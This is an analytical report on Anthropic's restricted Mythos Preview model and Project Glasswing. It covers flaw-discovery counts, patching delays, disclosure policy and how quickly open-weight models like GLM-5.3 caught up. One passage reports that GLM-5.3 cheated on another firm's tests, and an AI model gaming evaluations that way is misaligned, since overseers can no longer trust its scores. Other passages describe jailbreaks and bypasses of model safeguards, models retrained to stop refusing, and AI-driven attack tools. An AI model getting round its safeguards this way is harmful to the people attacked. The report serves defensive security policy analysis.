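The partners' own totals are far higher than the public records. Anthropic said that by 22 May, it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 firms, counting all severities.

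Part of the difference is the delay built into coordinated disclosure. Some flaws may also never appear in public records. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised false alarms less often than human testers. Yet in Mosk's data, Cloudflare published no flaws in April or May and about one a month over the summer. A company that runs a program on its own servers can fix it without asking customers to install anything, so it has less reason to publish the flaw. Mosk's figures may therefore miss much of what early access achieved at such companies.

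Mythos Preview's severity ratings are another reason for caution. Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious, and confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were serious. If partners relied on the model's ratings to a similar extent, the 10,000 would include many less serious flaws.

The totals kept growing. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. More than 33,000, including 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, had so far been rated high or critical. The figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That multiple is uncertain because partners with impressive results may have been more likely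 to answer.

Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected to the May figures because Anthropic would not release the details behind them. The objection is fair, so the public records matter because they come from hundreds of companies and independent bodies. They also show a sharp rise. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June and 2,500 in July for 21 major software makers and open-source projects, compared with about 490 in the highest month before the launch.

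Mozilla's experience with Firefox is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of two models on one product. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public model, Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. The restricted model, Mythos Preview, later found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Of these, 180 were high-severity, about 13 times as many as Opus 4.6 found.

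However, the two searches were not equally thorough. For Firefox 150, Mozilla had built a system around the model to generate tests, run many searches in parallel, remove duplicates and pass the results to engineers. Pesoli and colleagues argue that such systems, and the staff who check their output, account for much of the value. The size of the gap also depends on what is counted. Intel 471, a security company, reports that Opus 4.6 raised 112 issues in Firefox, of which only 22 received CVE identifiers. The 271 bugs are less than two and a half times the full 112.

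### How much was due to Mythos Preview?

Along with the model, Glasswing's members got usage credits from Anthropic, attention from senior managers and a reason to search code they might otherwise have left alone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) argues that this extra spending could explain much of the rise, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had used them as intensively.

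Public models were finding flaws before April. According to Intel 471, an AI system from the start-up AISLE discovered all 12 of the flaws that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, patched in January. AISLE says some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program without knowing where to look.

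The file-transfer tool curl was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly searched the code with several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined it. The model reported five problems, but only one was a real flaw, and it was minor. The other four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found better flaws than earlier tools had. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary business software, where earlier tools may have left much more to find. It does suggest that the restricted model adds less where people have already used public models thoroughly.

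Chinese firms also could not use Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February, so part of the gap between the two groups might come from that model. Mosk tried to separate the two models' contributions by estimating an additional effect from February onwards. This reduced the estimated effect of Mythos Preview from 120% to about 63%, and the February effect was about 57%. On these figures, each model accounts for roughly half of the rise.

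That split depends on the method. A version that gives more weight to firms with many flaws attributes nearly all of the rise to Mythos Preview. The February effect also covers March, when launch partners already had the restricted model, so it may include some of that model's effect. On the other hand, the credits arrived at about the same time as Mythos Preview, so the effect attributed to the model includes any effect of the extra spending. OpenAI's rival programme also overlapped, with GPT-5.5 released in late April and GPT-5.5-Cyber in early May. Palo Alto Networks, a launch partner, credited frontier models from both companies with doing a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks.

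At the average Glasswing firm, the number of flaws published each month rose by about 86. The firms' own teams found about 28 of these extra flaws and outsiders found about 36, while the rest have no finder named in the records. The rise in the teams' own finds, from four a month to 32, is the most direct evidence that access to the model mattered. But outsiders, most of whom didn't have access, accounted for more of the increase.

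The increase in published flaws also extended well beyond Glasswing. Companies and researchers worldwide published 4,417 flaws in February and 17,223 in November, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). From June to September, they published about 11,200 a month on average, and the 13 firms in Mosk's study accounted for about 1,900 of those. By then many other organisations had access to restricted models, and everyone could use newer public ones, so early access for Glasswing's first members can't explain most of the increase.

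Mythos Preview's advantage is clearer in writing exploits than in finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit-writing, and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, but even if he is right, it would still be ahead at writing exploits.

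Defenders benefit from that skill because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main practical advantages in searching code were probably fewer false alarms and better prioritization of which flaws to fix first. Both save time for engineers, who are harder to add than computing power. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them see which ones deserved attention.

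If money and organisation explain much of the results, labs could help many more defenders without giving them a restricted model. Anthropic's experience with Claude Security supports this. In the tool's first three weeks, business customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code.

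## Do the fixes reach the systems people use?

Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source projects still have no known patch, although the large software makers in Mosk's study fixed theirs about as quickly as before. Open-source software is harder to fix because companies everywhere build it into their products, but volunteers often maintain it.

### What the counts show

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the first results on 22 May. In the table below, the figures for serious flaws (high or critical severity) come from Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing. Most of the figures for all severities come from its public dashboard, as recorded in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

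| Stage at 22 May | Serious flaws | All severities |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | — |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 | — |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 |

Not every group of serious flaws in the table is a subset of the one above it. The 530 reports include 175 that Anthropic sent without checking, because the maintainers had asked for raw findings. The other 355 were of checked flaws, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The 355 and 827 add up to 1,182, more than the 1,094 in the table, probably because the counts rely on different people's severity ratings.

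Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 more serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. They had patched only 22 of the 1,066 less serious ones, or 2%, so they seem to have dealt with the worst flaws first. The 75 patches amount to only 1% of the 6,202 suspected flaws, but nobody had told the maintainers about most of those.

In June, Schneier called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had a patch. Anthropic had given three reasons: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get to fix a flaw, some maintainers don't announce their fixes, and many were overloaded.

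The first reason no longer explains much. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had risen from 6% to 12% since May, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had also risen, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The 1,596 flaws reported before 22 May had by then been known to the projects for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of them would still lack one.

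Some of those reports may never need a patch. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some of these may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reports duplicated others it had sent. The "confirmed" flaws also include some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code.

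The early data had other gaps. In June, VulnCheck noticed that the dashboard's count of fixed flaws had stayed at 27 for nearly three weeks, and that the dashboard omitted the one numbered flaw Anthropic had described at the launch, which was in the operating system FreeBSD. That flaw was on the list by November.

### Where the time goes

Suppose Mythos Preview finds a possible flaw in a free image library that two volunteers maintain. The hypothetical appointment-book company uses this library to display patients' X-rays. Several people have to act before a dental practice is safe.

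1. **Someone reproduces the flaw.** Anthropic pays six outside security firms to trigger each flaw again and judge how serious it is. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates.

2. **Someone checks for duplicates.** The volunteers may already have a fix, or another researcher may have reported the same flaw. If not, Anthropic or a security firm writes a detailed report.

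3. **The volunteers find time to read it.** They have to work out whether an attacker could control the input and which versions of the library are affected. Many maintainers do this at night and at weekends. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

4. **The volunteers write and test a patch.** It must not break the programs that depend on the library, and they may have to adapt it for older versions, which is called backporting. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but such an average can't include flaws that nobody has patched yet.

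5. **Everyone else installs it.** The appointment-book company has to notice the new version, test it with its own product and release an update. The dental practices then have to install that update.

Anthropic counts patches but doesn't track whether they reach the devices people use. One of its best-known finds was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library has a patch, but a device with an old copy stays vulnerable until its manufacturer sends out an update and the owner installs it.

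A company can repair its own code faster because it skips some of these steps. It pays engineers who know the code, has its own tests and can tell staff to drop other work. If the flaw is in a website it runs, it can also install the patch itself. These advantages help explain why Claude Security's business customers patched over 20 times as many flaws in three weeks as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by 22 May. The comparison is rough because the customers chose which flaws to fix and may have picked easy ones.

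When software makers fix flaws faster, they also create more work for their customers. A Palo Alto Networks release in May contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

### Who pays for a fix?

Cheaper searching has only a limited effect on the cost of a repair. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of each fix that maintainers accept as:

cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

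G is the cost of generating suspected flaws with AI, V is the cost of checking them, R is the cost of preparing patches and tests, and T is the cost of the maintainers' review and release work. N is the number of suspected flaws, and s is the share that are real. Proving that an attacker could use a flaw, when it is needed, adds a further cost.

In Anthropic's first search of Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. The cost is not public, so Pesoli and colleagues assume that the AI work cost $5,000 to $20,000 and that each report took half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour. With $10,000 for the AI and one hour of checking at $150, each accepted vulnerability costs about $455 in AI work and $764 in checking. If the AI were free, more than 60% of that total would remain, and the total does not include the cost of writing patches.

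Maintainers have to check any reports that the finder hasn't checked. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an independent check. At half an hour to two hours each, checking them would take maintainers 1,600 to 6,450 hours, or roughly one to four years of full-time work.

Pesoli and colleagues therefore want organisations that search open-source code for flaws to pay for checking and for a candidate patch before they contact the maintainers, and to include a test and an explanation of what the patch changes. They propose judging such searches by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. By that measure, a model that finds fewer flaws but raises fewer false alarms could be better.

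### How an unrepaired flaw helps attackers

Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that security now depends less on finding flaws than on how many of them a company fixes before it releases its software. Sistany measures this as:

coverage = flaws fixed / flaws identified

A company can fix a larger share of its confirmed flaws and still ship with more of them unfixed. Suppose the appointment-book company confirmed 40 flaws last year and fixed 30, which is a coverage of 75% with 10 flaws left. With a better model, it confirms 200 and fixes 160. Coverage rises to 80%, but the company now knowingly ships with 40 flaws. The same happened with Anthropic's open-source reports between May and November, when the patched share and the number of unpatched flaws both rose.

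The remaining flaws may also be worse than average, because companies tend to do easy repairs first. If the appointment book accepts every request from inside a practice's network, the company might have to redesign much of the program to fix it, and an attacker who gets into the network could read every patient's record. Sistany accepts that the difficulty of fixing a flaw is only loosely linked to how dangerous it is. Some flaws that attackers prize, such as memory errors in code that reads files from the internet, are usually easy to fix.

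A company's list of unfixed flaws is worth stealing because it saves an attacker from having to find and confirm the flaws. Sistany argues that the list is worth more to an attacker than the source code, yet many companies keep it in the same system as ordinary bug reports, where the same staff can see it.

Customers can't see the list, so they can't favour a supplier with fewer known flaws. The law does little to change this. Since 11 September the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies to give early warning of a flaw within 24 hours, but only once someone is exploiting it. Sistany suggests that buyers ask for coverage figures and details of how the company searched for flaws, because a company could otherwise improve its figure by searching less.

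A published patch also helps attackers until everyone has installed it. Nine days after the disclosure of a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between business systems, attackers were exploiting it and more than 7,500 servers were exposed, according to Root, which sells backported patches. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found, and many companies need more than nine days just to test an update.

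### A clearinghouse for reports

In section 2(d) of its June executive order, the White House told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from searching the same code twice, to confirm the flaws they find and to decide which patches are most urgent. The White House launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle, and participation is voluntary.

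Reports go into VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where software removes duplicates and ranks the rest for human analysts. The image library's volunteers could then get one confirmed report instead of six uncertain ones, and hospitals using the library could hear about the patch.

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, points out in the company's *Gold Eagle* that the clearinghouse can coordinate only its own participants, and that other researchers will keep writing directly to maintainers. She also told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the centre running VINCE has too few analysts for a programme this size, and that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target".

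Gold Eagle also overlaps with three private schemes that started within about a month of its launch. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, the security company Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell sells fixes. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government did not need to step in. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, thought the government could help most by telling people about flaws and how to respond to them. The government knows which industries hostile states and criminals are targeting, which private schemes may not know.

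There is little public evidence that Gold Eagle has sped up repairs. At the launch, the White House (2026) said the programme was already receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no figures. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described the programme's aims in September but reported no results. It also warned that a law shielding companies that share vulnerability information would expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it. Moussouris had urged organisers to record repair rates and times from the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

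### Three days, or the next upgrade

Government agencies and other organisations were already falling behind on patches before Mythos Preview existed. Sistany cites Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which found that in 2025 organisations fully repaired 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to have been exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations faced 78% more cases, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that they did less work. These flaws already had public warnings, and a flaw without one will probably get less attention.

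On 10 June CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction* lists the four tests that decide the order:

- whether the system is exposed to the internet;
- whether the flaw is in the catalogue;
- whether an attacker could automate the attack;
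- how much control a successful attack would give.

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four. For flaws at the other extreme, it can wait until the system's next major upgrade, which may have no date.

Sistany considers this sensible, because agencies can't fix everything at once and would ignore an order to try. The deadlines can also start when an agency finds the flaw on its own systems, before any attack. CISA can enforce the deadlines because agencies already send it automatic reports of the flaws on their networks, whereas no authority gets such reports from software makers.

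However, the tests give low priority to deep flaws in systems that are not exposed to the internet, and attackers can read the directive and guess where those flaws remain.

It is too early to judge the results of CISA's new directive. Ground News' *CISA Directive Revamps How Agencies Prioritize Vulnerable Systems* reports that agencies have 180 days to meet the full timelines, which gives them until about 7 December. The previous directive did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The new one does not bind hospitals or dental practices, though CISA encourages everyone to follow it.

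### Money and AI-written patches

Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups when it launched Glasswing, according to AppSec Santa (2026), compared with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. Of the $4 million, $2.5 million went to the Open Source Security Foundation and its Alpha-Omega project, which helps maintainers sort through bug reports, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The share of Anthropic's reported bugs that have been patched has doubled since May, but it would have risen anyway as maintainers worked through older reports, so the rise doesn't show what the money achieved.

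AI can also write the patches. Sistany cites research systems that produce a plausible patch for more than 80% of flaws in tests on C and C++ code. A patch counts as plausible if it stops the original attack and passes the program's existing tests. These flaws were already well understood, which made them easier to repair than most.

Sistany argues that writing patches faster can't solve the problem, because most of the work is in checking side effects, backporting, scheduling releases and getting customers to upgrade. This is a reasoned guess, since Sistany knows of no published breakdown of the effort involved. Anthropic's experience partly contradicts it, because the maintainers who asked for slower reports wanted more time to design patches. A good draft patch might therefore save volunteers a lot of work.

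Someone still has to understand each draft fix. Pesoli and colleagues observe that an engineer can review one security fix by hand but can't follow a hundred without tests and explanations, since each might change how the program behaves.

### Is it better not to look?

Finding more flaws might seem to make software more dangerous if maintainers can't keep up. Sistany traces this doubt to Eric Rescorla, who asked in 2004 whether finding security holes was a good idea. If a program has very many flaws, removing one hardly changes an attacker's chances.

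The usual reply is that the flaws exist whether or not anyone looks. Adam Chlipala, whose argument Sistany adopts, adds that most software used to be safe only because attacking it wasn't worth experts' time. AI reduces the expert time needed, so flaws that nobody bothered to look for are no longer safe to leave.

The reply is right about a flaw that stays secret, since a private report doesn't make the software weaker. But reporting can still do harm if the list leaks, if a report takes time away from fixing a more dangerous flaw, or if a patch reveals the flaw to people who would never have found it.

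Suppose a library has 100 flaws and attackers would find 20 of them on their own within a year. Defenders find all 100, and the maintainers patch 12, close to Anthropic's rate. On average, attackers would have found two or three of those 12, so users who install the patches are safer. But attackers can learn about the other nine or ten from the patches, which puts users who don't install the patches at greater risk. If attackers would find 80 of the 100 flaws on their own, the patches close nine or ten that attackers would have found and reveal only two or three that they would have missed.

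The case for searching therefore grows stronger as attackers get better models, and it is strongest where updates install automatically. The example also exaggerates the harm, because attackers don't use every flaw they could learn about. By the end of 2025, they had exploited only about 1% of the flaws published that year, according to a VulnCheck count cited by Pesoli and colleagues.

Sending reports more slowly would ease the load on volunteer maintainers but leave the lab holding more unreported flaws. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and maintainers had received reports of 1,862 of them. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or will never need a fix, but the rest could be used to attack widely used software, so Anthropic has to keep them secret. Sistany concludes that once defenders have several good scanners, they do more good by spending the next dollar on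 repairs, though not that they should stop looking for flaws.

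## How long does the head start last?

Members of Project Glasswing had a head start of roughly five months in writing exploits. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. By about the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that wrote exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. On a wider range of cyber tasks, open-weight models may have taken longer to catch up.

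### How a head start ends

A head start can end in several ways.

- **A rival releases an equal model.** OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Attackers still had to get past its safeguards.

- **An open-weight model catches up.** Attackers can then use it without any oversight, and can retrain it to stop refusing.

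- **The safeguards on a public version fail.** A jailbreak that worked on most requests to Fable 5 would give attackers much of what vetted users of Mythos 5 have. The disputed bypass in June did not go that far.

- **Someone leaks, steals or resells access.** In 2023 Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and the model was online a week later, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recount in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. A customer can also resell access to a model that stays on the lab's servers.

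- **A state builds its own.** An intelligence service has no reason to announce that it has done so, and defenders may not know that their head start over it has ended.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

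The two ends of the newer range come from different tests. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. In the simulated network attack "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. UK AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

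Other estimates fall in or near the same range. Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder, based on how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that models can complete. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models on Epoch AI's combined index of cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

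It is unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI estimates that their lag across all abilities has averaged only four months since January. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February on cyber tasks and one from December overall, which suggests a shorter lag in hacking than in general.

The cheaper models also let an attacker try more often. UK AISI spent about $85 on each long run of a simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimates that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

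### When was a match for Mythos Preview due?

Adding each lag to 7 April, the date of Anthropic's announcement, gives a rough date for a comparable open-weight model. Anthropic's June forecast differs because it also covered other companies' closed models.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag | Match due |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2025 models | Several kinds of cyber test | 6–10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
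| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Lyptus Research | Length of tasks completed | 5.7 months | Late September 2026 |
| Lee and Barry | Combined index of cyber tests | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | When many other companies would catch up | 6–12 months from June | December 2026 to June 2027 |

These dates assume that open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly as with earlier models. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict this, because Mythos Preview was such a large jump. Epoch AI had put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it, catching up between March and June 2027.

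Z.ai was much faster than that.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Glasswing's launch partners are already using Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| Late April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights for two weeks |
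| About 28 August | Anyone can download GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Anthropic says that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" |

The release of GLM-5.3's weights came a little under five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Partners who started in March had five to six months before that release.

Z.ai caught up without a new base model. Its model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Forecasters who rely on past lags can't easily anticipate a jump that takes one lab two months.

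Z.ai also ran a small early-access programme, giving selected security partners the model in a controlled environment. It released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is less than the median time a published Firefox fix takes to reach users.

### Is GLM-5.3 really a match?

Anthropic's evidence is strongest for writing exploits. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the company's results on two tests. In one, which used known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In the other, which had 100 tasks based on open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero on the second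 test.

An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 turn Firefox fixes that had not yet shipped into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

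Lee and Barry's index gives a less alarming result. It puts GLM-5.3, at its release, six to seven months behind the leading models, or about level with those available in January or February, when Opus 4.6 was among the best and Mythos Preview had not been announced. The index combines more tests than Anthropic used, so GLM-5.3 may have caught up in exploit-writing and still be behind elsewhere. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model cheated in separate tests by the company Irregular, so some of its scores may also be too high.

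Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people see open-weight rivals as dangerous, which is a reason to want tests by others. The US government's tests are broadly consistent with Anthropic's view. CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's account of its own tests.

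Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards. An attacker could therefore use most of GLM-5.3's capabilities, whereas an attacker using GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 first had to defeat much stronger protections.

Meanwhile, the best closed models improved again. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 1 December that two models had solved UK AISI's hardest simulated attack, which contained no planted flaw. If the four-to-seven-month lag applies to them, open-weight models could do the same between April and July 2027. Defenders with continued access to the newest models therefore get a series of short head starts, while the head start for those who got only Mythos Preview has already ended.

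### The attacks of autumn 2026

In early November the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers take software that security testers built to let an AI model plan and carry out an attack, and connect it to a cheap open-weight model or one they access through an illegal reseller. Artex, the most prominent of these tools, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored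 groups use it.

Reports from other countries support this. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate rose more than sevenfold. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported.

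The NCSC's description of the attacks gives several reasons to doubt that the end of the head start caused the rise, even though the rise began within days or weeks of GLM-5.3's release.

The weaknesses were not new. The NCSC's examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, which an AI system can find in minutes. An attacker can use either without writing a browser exploit, so an older open-weight model might have been enough. The attack tools could also have caused much of the rise, since they make any capable model faster, more thorough and more persistent.

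Some of the increase may come from better detection. The NCSC says these tools are "noisy", which makes them easy to notice, and organisations that have read about AI attacks are more likely to look for them. The Japanese figures count reports of breaches, which don't establish which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

A stronger case would need records from the attacked systems that show which model was used, or a comparison between organisations that were equally exposed to all attacks except those that only a Mythos-class model could carry out. Neither the British warning nor the Japanese count provides either.

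The same facts make the attacks a poor test of whether early access worked. Glasswing's members mostly searched for flaws in code, and patching a browser doesn't remove a key that a hospital left on a public server. The NCSC believes good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Many organisations could have had the protection they lacked in the autumn without using a restricted model.

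### The adaptation buffer

Some policy researchers call the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". The term implies that society can delay the spread but probably not prevent it, so the value of the delay depends on how people use the time.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that restricting a capability gets harder as more developers can afford to build it. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They add that restriction blocks useful work. For both reasons, they want society to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, and they group the options by when they take effect.

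- **Avoidance** makes harmful use harder or more costly, for example by prosecuting people who resell access to attackers.
- **Defence** makes an attack less likely to succeed, for example by repairing software.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after an attack has succeeded. A dental practice with a recent copy of its appointment book can keep seeing patients while someone rebuilds its computers.

On this view, an organisation can use the buffer without early access. The dental practice can make backups, remove old accounts and turn on automatic updates while Glasswing's members are still searching their code. But it has to know time is limited. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defences within months, not years.

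One objection to early access is that the buffer is too short to matter. Tom Uren made this case prematurely in a Lawfare newsletter on 26 June, when he argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over withholding Mythos moot. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, was at the level of Opus 4.6, and Glasswing's members had about two more months of head start. They published many more flaws in those months than in April and May. But Uren was right that the gap was closing, and a software maker that began planning in June had little time left.

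Z.ai objects that early access leaves out most defenders. It argued that advanced tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams instead of a few companies, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen. Z.ai has a product to promote, and it too gave selected partners its model first. Still, restricting access does delay defenders as well as attackers.

### Who does a delay hold back?

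*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this drawback mathematically. When a lab restricts a model, everyone without access looks for a substitute. A criminal group might steal weights, buy resold access or use a foreign model, while a small hospital may have no such options. If well-resourced attackers find a substitute before defenders do, the restriction gives the attackers an advantage.

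In the model, each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute at any moment. Attackers do so at a rate of λ<sub>S</sub> per year and defenders at a rate of λ<sub>D</sub>, so their average waits are 1/λ<sub>S</sub> and 1/λ<sub>D</sub> years. Restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when:

λ<sub>S</sub> > λ<sub>D</sub>

Commey's illustrative rates of obtaining a substitute for the restricted model are 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At these rates, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year of restriction. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have raised the share with access by 39 percentage points among attackers and 50 among defenders.

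The lab may still be right not to release it. The calculation covers only attackers with the means to find a substitute. Opportunistic attackers, who have neither the skill nor the money, might never find one, so a release could raise their access by almost 100 points. Restriction can be worthwhile because it stops them, even if it barely slows a foreign intelligence service. A release also can't be undone if the harm turns out to be worse than expected.

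If a state already has an equally capable model, restricting the lab's version doesn't take that capability away, but it may deny domestic defenders a useful tool. Commey finds that restriction is then justified only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

### Will defenders finish in time?

Commey also models early access for selected defenders, followed by a release to everyone. The head start succeeds only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of this is:

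P = μ / (μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>)

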